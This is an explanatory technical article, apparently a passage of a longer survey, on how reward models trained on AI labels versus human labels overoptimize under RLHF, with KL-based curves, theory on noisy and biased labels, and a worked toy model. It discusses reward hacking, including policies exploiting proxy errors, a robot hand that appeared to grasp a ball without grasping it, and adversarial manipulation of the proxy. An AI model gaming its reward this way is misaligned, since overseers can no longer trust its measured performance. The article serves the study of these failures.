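# Proxy and gold reward under optimization when reward models learn from AI labels

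## How the curves are drawn, and what AI labels change

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and a language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, so if training pushes hard enough towards high scores, the language model starts to produce answers that the reward model rates highly and people do not. Researchers call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

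Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have another language model do the comparing, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). AI labels are cheap and plentiful, but the model that produces them has its own biases, and a reward model may learn them. Researchers therefore want to know whether a reward model trained on AI labels becomes unreliable earlier in optimization than one trained on human labels. To find out, they compare two scores. The proxy reward is the score that training tries to raise, and the gold reward is a more trusted score used only for checking. The usual plot shows both against how far the language model has moved from its starting point.

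### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts, using a method that much later work follows. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the policy (the language model being trained), the reference policy (the same model before any optimization) and the post's author. A hired labeler then compared two summaries at a time and picked the better one.

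They then fitted a reward model to the picks. A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, so that any response to any prompt gets a score r. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the prediction is a coin flip. If A scores 1 point higher, the labeler should pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labeler's actual picks as probable as possible, which means minimizing

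loss = − average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on a pair is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's.

This formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons can therefore determine only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average human-written summary, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set it at the average response of the reference policy.

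The spread of the scores also depends on how consistent the labeler is. Suppose one labeler prefers response A to response B 73% of the time and another prefers it 95% of the time. Both favor A, but a reward model trained on the second labeler's choices will score the two responses about three times as far apart. A single language model answering a fixed prompt is probably more consistent than a crowd of contractors, so raw scores from an AI-labeled and a human-labeled reward model may not be in the same units.

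Once the reward model is ready, the labeler drops out and optimization begins. The simplest method is best-of-n, which involves no training: sample n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) and, like most of their successors, subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy:

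reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the probability of y under the policy, and π_ref is its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The penalty makes the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

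### Letting a language model do the comparing

RLAIF changes the labeling step. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes what it calls the canonical version, in which an off-the-shelf language model is given instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and is asked to name the better one as "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues use the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. Language models tend to favor a response because of its position, so Lee and colleagues ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the results. They can also have the labeler write out its reasoning before it chooses. A reward model then trains on these labels, which Lee and colleagues note amounts to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output. The reinforcement learning that follows is the same as in RLHF.

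"RLAIF vs. RLHF" traces the idea of training reward models on AI labels to Constitutional AI, a 2022 project by Bai and colleagues in which the reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI comparisons. The paper also proposes direct-RLAIF, which uses no reward model. Instead, the AI labeler rates each response from 1 to 10 during training, and that rating is the reward. A language model in this role is usually called an AI judge.

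### Distance in nats

The horizontal axis of the plot needs a number for how far the policy has moved. Researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

To estimate the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy, researchers sample responses from the optimized policy, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under that policy than under the reference policy, and average over many responses and prompts. The result is measured in nats. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. At 10 nats, a typical response from the optimized policy is about 22,000 times more likely than it was under the reference policy.

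OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* considers the special case of a policy that samples from the reference policy until a response falls into some acceptable set. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so accepting only the top thousandth of responses gives a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-n does something close to accepting the top 1/n, which suggests a divergence of about log n, though the exact figure is a little lower.

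The derivation is short. Rank every possible response by proxy reward on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A response from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of n such draws lands near the top, with probability density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) writes as one integral:

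KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL in nats | √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 2.44 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Going from 1,024 samples to 60,000 takes almost sixty times as much compute and adds about 4 nats. Best-of-n is therefore practical only for modest amounts of optimization, and going much further requires reinforcement learning.

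The formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although papers had quoted it as an equality for years. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. However many samples the model draws, selection can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability and gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 1,024 the formula gives 5.9 nats. The gap arises because the samples repeat. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the n draws almost never coincide, which is a fair assumption for paragraphs of free text but not for one-word answers.

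The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so best-of-n is convenient for comparing labelers. Under the formula's assumptions, choosing the best of 1,024 responses moves the policy by 5.9 nats whether the reward model was trained on human or AI labels. In reinforcement learning, however, two runs of equal length can end at different distances, so researchers have to estimate KL from samples and compare the runs at equal KL.

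A nat of KL also doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal. A peak at 6 nats under best-of-n and a peak at 20 nats under reinforcement learning therefore don't show which reward model is more robust.

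### Reading the plot

For best-of-n, a single batch of responses is enough to draw the whole curve. OpenAI describes scoring every response in the batch with both the proxy and the gold. Then, for each n, they take the response with the highest proxy score from every possible subset of n responses and average the gold scores of those picks. For reinforcement learning, researchers save copies of the policy during training, have each copy answer held-out prompts, and score the answers with both the proxy and the gold. When people provide the gold scores, each point on the curve requires a new round of ratings. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of β values and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

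The horizontal axis usually shows the square root of KL, because reward is proportional to √KL, at least near the start. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains why. KL is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference policy, so a small change in the policy raises KL in proportion to the square of the change. The reward rises in direct proportion to the change, because nobody had tuned the reference policy for this reward and there is no reason to expect that policy to maximize it. On a square-root axis the early part of the curve is a straight line, which makes any later bend easy to see.

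In a typical plot, both lines start at zero on the left, where the policy and the reference policy coincide. The proxy line rises almost linearly. The gold line rises less steeply, peaks and then falls. If it drops below zero, the optimized policy is worse than the one training started from. Gao and colleagues fitted simple equations to the gold line, so that a few numbers describe its whole course. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the peak the "hacking threshold", because moving the policy further from the reference policy after that point only lowers the gold reward.

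Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, tests for overoptimization by checking whether the proxy reward rises and the gold reward falls from one point in a run to the next. A gap between the curves is not enough. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus a constant, the two scores disagree on every response but rank all responses identically, so no amount of optimization will do harm. Khalaf and colleagues list four courses the gold reward can take under an imperfect proxy: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall (the familiar hump), fall and then rise, or fall from the beginning.

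Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes them in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, as measured by the same metric. An overoptimized policy improves on its training metric even for new prompts, but that metric doesn't match the intended goal.

The lines also show averages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) objects that comparing mean proxy and mean gold reward on held-out prompts misses disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which are the ones optimization selects for. Two reward models can therefore have similar averages but differ on the responses that will matter later.

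### Two errors and three possible golds

A policy trained on a reward model can go wrong for two separate reasons. Reward-model error is disagreement between the reward model and the labeler it is meant to imitate. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the longer answer in the training pairs happens to be better, so the reward model learns to always score longer answers higher, and the policy ends up writing longer answers than the labeler would prefer. Labeler error is disagreement between the labeler and what people want on reflection. If an AI labeler prefers long answers, the policy will become long-winded even if the reward model copies the labeler's preference perfectly.

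Human labelers make errors too. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which the labelers thought the model's summaries were good but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it. For AI judges, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the gold reward plus bias plus noise. Bias is the part of labeler error that recurs in the same direction, noise is the part that varies at random, and the two behave quite differently under optimization.

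The source of the gold reward determines which of these errors a plot can reveal. The easiest choice is to use the labeler itself. Gao and colleagues had one large reward model label all the training pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then used the large model as the gold. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in such experiments is much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture in full, and the difference in size imitates that. Because the labeler is also the gold, its labels are correct by definition, and the plot can show only reward-model error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. If an AI labeler favored long answers, the plot would not reveal that bias, because the gold reward would favor them too.

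A closely related design splits the human comparisons in half, trains one reward model on each half, and uses the second to check policies optimized against the first. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used this design and acknowledged that the two models may fail in the same places. Both models also learn any errors their shared labelers made.

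Another choice is a stronger AI judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on the verdicts of small judges and checked the policies with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used GPT-5-mini for the proxy reward and the larger GPT-5 for some parts of the true reward. A stronger judge can expose the weaker judge's mistakes, but not the mistakes they share, and models with similar training may well share many.

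The most expensive choice is people. Against human ratings, an AI-labeled reward model has nowhere to hide either kind of error. A human-labeled one gets easier treatment, since the raters are likely to have the same habits as the people who labeled its training pairs. The choice of gold therefore tilts any comparison between the two:

| Gold reward | What it can show in an AI-labeled reward model | What it can show in a human-labeled reward model |
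|---|---|---|
| The AI labeler | Reward-model error only | Reward-model error, plus every point on which people and the AI disagree |
| A stronger AI judge | Reward-model error, plus labeler errors that the judge does not share | Reward-model error, plus every point on which people and the judge disagree |
| People | Both errors | Reward-model error, plus labeler errors that the raters do not share |

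If reward models trained on AI labels do better under optimization when an AI provides the gold reward, or those trained on human labels do better when people provide it, part of the result may come from grading one side by its own standard. Direct-RLAIF, by contrast, has no reward model to introduce error, so any faults people find in the policy come from the AI judge.

### Four meanings of "faster"

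To claim that AI-labeled reward models "overoptimize faster" is to claim at least one of four things, each of which a plot can confirm or refute:

- The gold reward peaks earlier, at a smaller KL divergence.
- The peak is lower, so the best policy that anyone can get from the reward model is worse.
- The fall after the peak is steeper, so overshooting by a few nats costs more.
- At equal proxy reward, the gap between proxy and gold is larger, so more of the apparent progress is false.

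Which of two reward models overoptimizes faster can depend on the measure used and how far the user optimizes. Suppose two hypothetical reward models have gold curves that are parabolas in √KL starting at zero. With the human-labeled model, gold reward reaches a peak of 1.0 at 9 nats. With the AI-labeled model, it reaches a peak of 1.2 at 4 nats. Judging by peak location, the AI-labeled model overoptimizes faster. But its gold reward stays higher until about 8 nats, so it is the better choice for best-of-n with fewer than roughly 8,000 samples. By 16 nats its gold reward is back to zero, while the human-labeled model still gives 0.89.

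The location of a proxy's errors matters as much as their number. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyzes artificial proxies that are correct except that they reverse the order of the best few percent of responses. Performance can look acceptable at small KL and then collapse. Best-of-n sampling shows why, since the best of 4 responses comes from the proxy's top 1% only about 4% of the time, while the best of 1,024 almost always does. A reward model with such errors could have the same gold-reward curve as another model in a short experiment but a much steeper decline in a long one.

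The gap at equal proxy reward doesn't involve KL, so the warning against comparing different optimizers by their KL doesn't apply to it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses a related ratio, which it calls the degree of overoptimization. If a policy receives a reward of c from the proxy, it receives d times c from the gold, and the further d falls below 1, the more of the gain is illusory. Both measures depend on units, however, and Wahi cautions that changing the proxy's scale or offset changes the gap. This is a particular problem for AI labels. If a more consistent labeler stretches the scores by a factor of three, a proxy reward of 3 from its reward model reflects no more optimization than a proxy reward of 1 from the other. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy scores afterward to fit soft labels from the gold model. A comparison between human and AI labels needs the same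 rescaling, with one gold model for both reward models, because calibrating each to its own labeler would leave their scales mismatched.

Some experiments never reach a peak. A best-of-16 run covers 1.8 nats, and if the gold reward is still rising there, the run can measure the gap but can't test the first three claims.

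## What theory predicts for noisy and for biased labels

People who train language models often say that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Lambert gives this as a rule of thumb. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) reports it as a common description and adds the usual worry that if a consistent labeler works from flawed principles, training will pass on the flaws just as consistently.

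If the rule holds, whether AI labels make a reward model overoptimize faster depends on how each kind of error changes the gold curve. In simple models, random error unrelated to quality delays the gold curve's peak, while a bias towards something that people like only in moderation brings the peak forward and lowers it. The effect is less clear when the random error is larger for some responses than for others, or when a reward model learns from a limited number of noisy labels.

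### How far the rule of thumb holds

The claim about noise has some support. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen-3-32B judge each pair of responses 32 times, in random order. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a pair matched the majority verdict for helpfulness, and 88.1% for summaries. Two people who judged 50 comparisons per task agreed 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. Coin flips would give 50%.

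But the first two figures measure how often a model agrees with itself, while the other two measure how often different people agree. Banerjee and colleagues found that two different AI judges agreed 84% of the time on helpfulness and 66% on summaries, only slightly more than the people did. The human sample is also tiny, and both annotators helped write the paper. Even a labeler that agrees with itself can be biased, and taking the majority of 32 votes removes most of the noise from its verdict but not the bias.

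The claim that human labels have low bias has less support. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. With few annotators per prompt, some verdicts would flip by chance. But random errors tend to cancel in an average, so such a large shift in mean ratings suggests that much of the inconsistency wasn't random.

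Both kinds of labeler therefore make both kinds of error, and the rule of thumb is at best a claim about proportions.

### The best policy at a given KL

To work out what an error does to the curve, one first needs to know where optimization leads. Suppose an ideal optimizer looks for the policy π that maximizes

t · E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π[r] is the average proxy reward under π. The number t sets how hard the optimizer pushes, and is one over the penalty coefficient β. The solution is an exponential tilt of the reference policy:

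π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(t·r(y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(t·r) under the reference policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is classical. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a short proof. Writing out the KL divergence between any policy π and the tilt gives

KL(π ‖ π_t) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − t · E_π[r] + log Z

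and rearranging gives

t · E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π_t)

The left side is the optimizer's objective. On the right, log Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π_t. A policy with the same KL from the reference policy as the tilt therefore can't have a higher proxy reward, because it would then score higher on the objective.

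The tilt explains the straight proxy line in the usual plot. Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting slides the whole bell curve to the right by tσ² without changing its shape, and costs t²σ²/2 nats. Eliminating t leaves

proxy gain = σ · √(2·KL)

The exponential also explains the late collapse that *Chasing the Tail* found when a proxy misranks the best responses. Suppose σ is 1 and t is 3, which takes the policy 4.5 nats from the reference policy. The probability of a response two standard deviations above average, relative to that of a response two standard deviations below, then grows by a factor of about 160,000. Errors about the worst responses hardly matter, because the optimized policy almost never produces them.

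*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the tilt, which real optimizers only approximate, as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It finds that peak gold reward under the tilt grows with the number of comparisons in the same pattern as under best-of-n.

### Why independent noise only slows things down

The simplest kind of error is noise that has nothing to do with quality. Let the proxy be X̂ = X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is independent noise, and let both be normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the average gold reward of responses with a proxy score of x̂:

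E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Manheim and Garrabrant called this effect regressional Goodhart in their 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart effects. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point better on the gold reward, and the other point is noise. If the noise has twice the variance of the gold reward, only a third of the apparent gain is real on average.

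The fraction can be tiny, but it is never negative. With any amount of noise, a higher proxy score therefore means a higher expected gold reward, and the gold curve never turns down. The same holds, up to a small correction, if the noise is confined to a narrow range rather than normally distributed.

Combining this with the tilt shows what the noise costs:

gold gain = √(2·KL) · Var(X) / √(Var(X) + Var(Z))

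Reaching a given gold reward takes 1 + Var(Z)/Var(X) times as much KL as it would without noise, or twice as much when the two variances are equal.

Gao and colleagues did see their gold curves turn down, so they concluded that there was another effect as well. They fitted the best-of-n results with R = αd − βd², where d is √KL. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy line to regressional Goodhart, but this doesn't explain β, the coefficient that bends the curve down.

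### Errors that can bend the curve

They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, one of the types in the taxonomy. The reward model has learned patterns that hold among its training examples, and optimization pushes the policy to where they no longer hold. Their example of a reward model that always scores longer answers higher is one such case. A reward model that ignores some feature people care about fails in much the same way, because the policy can sacrifice that feature without lowering its reward.

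Causal Goodhart arises when two things are correlated without one causing the other. Informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy may then write longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart on a plot, since the extra length neither helps nor harms.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their fitted curves may not hold for models that can.

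Label bias fits best under the extremal and causal categories. If an AI labeler prefers long answers, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, which is inaccurate from the start and becomes more so the further the policy optimizes for it. Label noise seems to fit the harmless regressional category, provided the noise has thin tails and is independent of quality. If either assumption fails, the reward curve can look very different.

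### Rare but enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error that is occasionally huge. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

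Suppose, for example, that a response has a 1/x³ chance of scoring above x for large x, so one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Now change the policy so that one response in a thousand scores that high. This adds at least 1 point to the average proxy reward. Those responses are now a million times more likely but still rare, so the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × log 1,000,000, or 0.014 nats. Raising the score threshold and making responses above it proportionally rarer brings the KL divergence closer to zero for the same gain. With a normal distribution, scores above 1,000 are so improbable that the same change requires about 500 nats.

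Such a policy's average gold reward is no higher than the reference policy's, because its ordinary responses are unchanged and its highest-scoring responses score highly because of the error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the gold reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit.

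The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the reference policy, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one of which, Starling 7B-alpha, comes from an RLAIF project. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, Starling's scores were close to normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would increase KL by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. No search can cover every possible sequence, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, but these results give no evidence that AI labels produce heavy tails.

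In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence as a remedy. KL averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratios first and then takes the logarithm, so a few very large ratios can dominate it. In the invented example, the Rényi divergence is about 6.9 nats, compared with 0.014 for KL. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, they found that penalties of this kind kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did.

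### Noise that depends on quality

If open reward models are light-tailed and their errors are independent of quality, the theorems imply no overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

One of their examples is important for the claim about noise. Gold reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy matches it exactly for responses more than 1 point above or below the average. For the responses in between, the proxy adds random error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality. A labeler who recognizes excellent and terrible answers but guesses about the rest might produce errors like these.

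When responses are selected by proxy score, those scoring above 1 have an average gold reward of 0.74. Those scoring above 3 average only 0.34, because excellent answers are rarer than large errors, so most of these responses are mediocre answers whose errors raised their scores. So stronger selection lowers the average gold reward even though the proxy has no bias. Kwa and colleagues put the eventual limit at zero. That looks like a mistake, since the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to score highly, and under extreme selection the average rises back towards 1. In either case, selection never reaches the excellent answers, which it would reach if the error were independent of quality.

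It isn't enough, then, to know that human labels are noisy. It also matters where the noise is.

### A formula for the start of the curve

Choi and colleagues offer a way to predict the early part of the gold curve before any optimization. For a small tilt,

gain in gold reward ≈ A·√KL + B·KL

with

A = √2 · Cov(J, r) / σ_r

B = κ(J, r, r) / σ_r² − 2 · Cov(J, r) · κ(r, r, r) / (3·σ_r⁴)

Here J is the gold reward, r is the proxy reward, and σ_r is the standard deviation of r. κ(J, r, r) is the average of (J − mean J)·(r − mean r)², and κ(r, r, r) is the average of (r − mean r)³, which measures how lopsided the proxy scores are. All of these statistics are computed under the reference policy.

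The derivation expands the gold gain and the KL in powers of t. The gold gain is t·Cov(J, r) + t²·κ(J, r, r)/2 plus smaller terms, and the KL is t²·σ_r²/2 + t³·κ(r, r, r)/3 plus smaller terms. Solving the KL expression for t and substituting the result into the gold gain gives A and B.

A sets the initial slope and equals the correlation between proxy and gold, times the standard deviation of the gold, times √2. B determines how the curve bends. Its first term is negative when responses with unusually high or low proxy scores are worse than average. Its second term corrects for skew in the proxy scores. If the proxy has a long tail of high scores and tracks the gold at all, the same tilt requires more KL. Multiplying the proxy by 3 changes neither coefficient, so it doesn't matter if human-labeled and AI-labeled reward models have scores in different units.

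To test it, Choi and colleagues used datasets in which several people had rated the same texts. They estimated A and B on 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest, over 50 random splits. In one test, GPT-4o judged summaries and human ratings served as the gold. At a KL of 0.10, favoring the summaries that GPT-4o scored highly raised the human rating by 0.068 on average. The prediction was off by 0.012 on average, and by 0.017 without the B term. They also tried a forecast based only on variances, which would be right if GPT-4o used the human scale and its errors were unrelated to quality. It was off by 0.15, more than twice the gain.

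On ratings of coherence, GPT-4o had a B of −0.07, so the human gain was already starting to level off. ROUGE-1, a much cruder proxy that counts words shared with a reference summary, had a B of +0.02. This is some evidence that an AI judge's errors make the human gain level off, but it covers only one judge and one quality of summaries.

Choi and colleagues also checked the formula only up to a KL of 0.10 nats for most purposes, and even best-of-2 moves the policy 0.19 nats. Within the tested range, the B term typically made up only 1–13% of the predicted gain, so the tests provide little evidence about the bend that produces a peak. Extrapolating GPT-4o's coherence curve would put its peak at about 23 nats, more than 200 times the upper limit of that range, and Choi and colleagues state explicitly that a negative B doesn't predict a downturn. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model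 directly on preference pairs, with a separate reward model as the gold, and it achieved only about half the gain of the ideal tilt at the same KL.

### A worked example

A toy model can show the whole curve. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no real system is this simple. Suppose a response has a quality q and a length L, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions under the reference policy. People like quality without limit, and they like length up to a point:

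gold = q + L − 0.25·(L² − 1)

The −1 makes the average gold reward zero at the start. At a given quality, gold reward rises with length until L = 2 and then falls. Compare three proxies:

- Accurate: q + L. It has the right slopes near the reference policy but misses the squared term.
- Noisy: q + L + independent normal noise with variance 2.
- Biased: q + 2L. It gives length twice the weight it should have.

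If a proxy gives a standard normal feature a weight w, tilting by t moves the feature's average from 0 to t·w, leaves its variance at 1, and adds t²w²/2 nats of KL divergence from the original distribution.

With the accurate proxy, average quality and average length both move to t. The KL is t²/2 + t²/2 = t². The average of L² − 1 is now t², so gold reward is 2t − 0.25t². Gold reward peaks at 4, when t = 4 and KL is 16.

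With the noisy proxy, quality and length still move to t, so gold reward is still 2t − 0.25t², with a peak of 4 at t = 4. But the optimizer also selects for high noise, which adds t² nats to the KL. The total KL is then 2t², or 32 nats at the peak.

Optimizing the biased proxy moves quality to t and length to 2t. The KL is t²/2 + 4t²/2 = 2.5t², and gold reward is t + 2t − 0.25·(2t)² = 3t − t². Gold reward peaks at only 2.25, when t = 1.5 and the KL is 5.6.

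| Proxy | Correlation with gold | Gold at 1 nat | Gold at 5.6 nats | Gold at 16 nats | Gold at 32 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.97 | 1.75 | 3.34 | 4.00 (peak) | 3.31 |
| Noisy | 0.69 | 1.29 | 2.65 | 3.66 | 4.00 (peak) |
| Biased | 0.92 | 1.50 | 2.25 (peak) | 1.19 | −2.07 |

The formula for A and B reproduces all three curves exactly because every proxy here is normally distributed and the gold reward has no terms above quadratic. A is 2 and B is −0.25 for the accurate proxy; A is 1.41 and B is −0.125 for the noisy proxy; and A is 1.90 and B is −0.4 for the biased proxy.

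On the reference policy's own responses, the biased proxy agrees with the gold reward much more closely than the noisy one does, so someone choosing by agreement would pick the biased one. Optimizing it gives better results up to a KL of about 3.1 nats, roughly that of best-of-60. Beyond that, the noisy proxy is better, and by 32 nats optimizing the biased one has made the policy worse than it was before optimization.

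The biased proxy overoptimizes faster than the noisy one in most senses. Gold reward peaks earlier and lower with the biased proxy, then falls more steeply. Which proxy has the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at equal proxy reward depends on the units. At a raw proxy reward of 2, gold reward is 0.94 with the noisy proxy and 1.04 with the biased one, so the noisy proxy has the larger gap. If each proxy is rescaled so that one point of proxy reward initially brings one point of gold reward, the gap at a proxy reward of p is p²/9 for the biased proxy and p²/16 for the noisy one, the same as for the accurate proxy.

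The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. A proxy that gives length too little weight, q + 0.5L, has the same correlation with the gold and the same initial slope as q + 2L. But its gold reward, 1.5t − 0.0625t², peaks at 9, at a KL of 90. This peak is higher than the accurate proxy's because optimization mostly raises quality, which people always want more of, rather than length. The pessimistic prediction for AI labels therefore requires AI labelers to overvalue things that people tire of, such as length.

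### How noise in labels becomes bias in a proxy

The toy model adds noise directly to the proxy's scores. Real label noise is in the comparisons that the reward model learns from, and training on them can change the noise's effect.

With unlimited data, random label noise can be nearly harmless. If a fifth of a labeler's picks flip at random, a response that would otherwise win 95% of its comparisons still wins 77%. The reward model's scores move closer together, as they would with any less consistent labeler, but their order stays the same.

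*RLHF-V* (2023), which studies models that handle both images and text, divides the difference between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts: the behavior people truly prefer, shallow features that correlate with it, and random variation. The random variation doesn't bias learning by itself, but the model needs more labels to find the true preference. If the preference is wrongly attributed to the shallow features, the model learns to exploit them. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) reaches a related conclusion by analyzing the training objective mathematically. It treats AI labels as true labels corrupted by a random process, and shows that training on them amounts to optimizing a biased objective on clean data.

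Length is easier for a reward model to detect than quality. Suppose that in the toy model, noisy labels halve the learned weight on quality and leave the weight on length unchanged. The proxy becomes 0.5q + L, which is half the biased proxy, q + 2L. The two proxies rank every response the same way, so gold reward peaks at the same 5.6 nats and the same value of 2.25. A noisy labeler with no particular preference for length can therefore produce the same curve as a consistent labeler who overvalues it. How often that happens depends on how much harder quality is to learn than length, so it has to be measured in experiments that deliberately corrupt labels.

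## Experiments in which a large reward model stands in for people

Plotting a gold curve from human ratings requires enough labels at each point to detect small differences in quality, and enough points to fit an equation. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human labels by having one large reward model both label the training pairs and score the optimized policies. Most later experiments on overoptimization have copied this design.

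### The design

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt, scored both with the gold model, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, however small the margin. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human-written demonstrations. The researchers optimized it with either best-of-n or PPO, and used a KL penalty in only one set of experiments.

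The raw scores of different reward models aren't comparable, so Gao and colleagues recentered each model's scores by subtracting the average score of the reference policy's responses, which makes every curve start at zero. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation.

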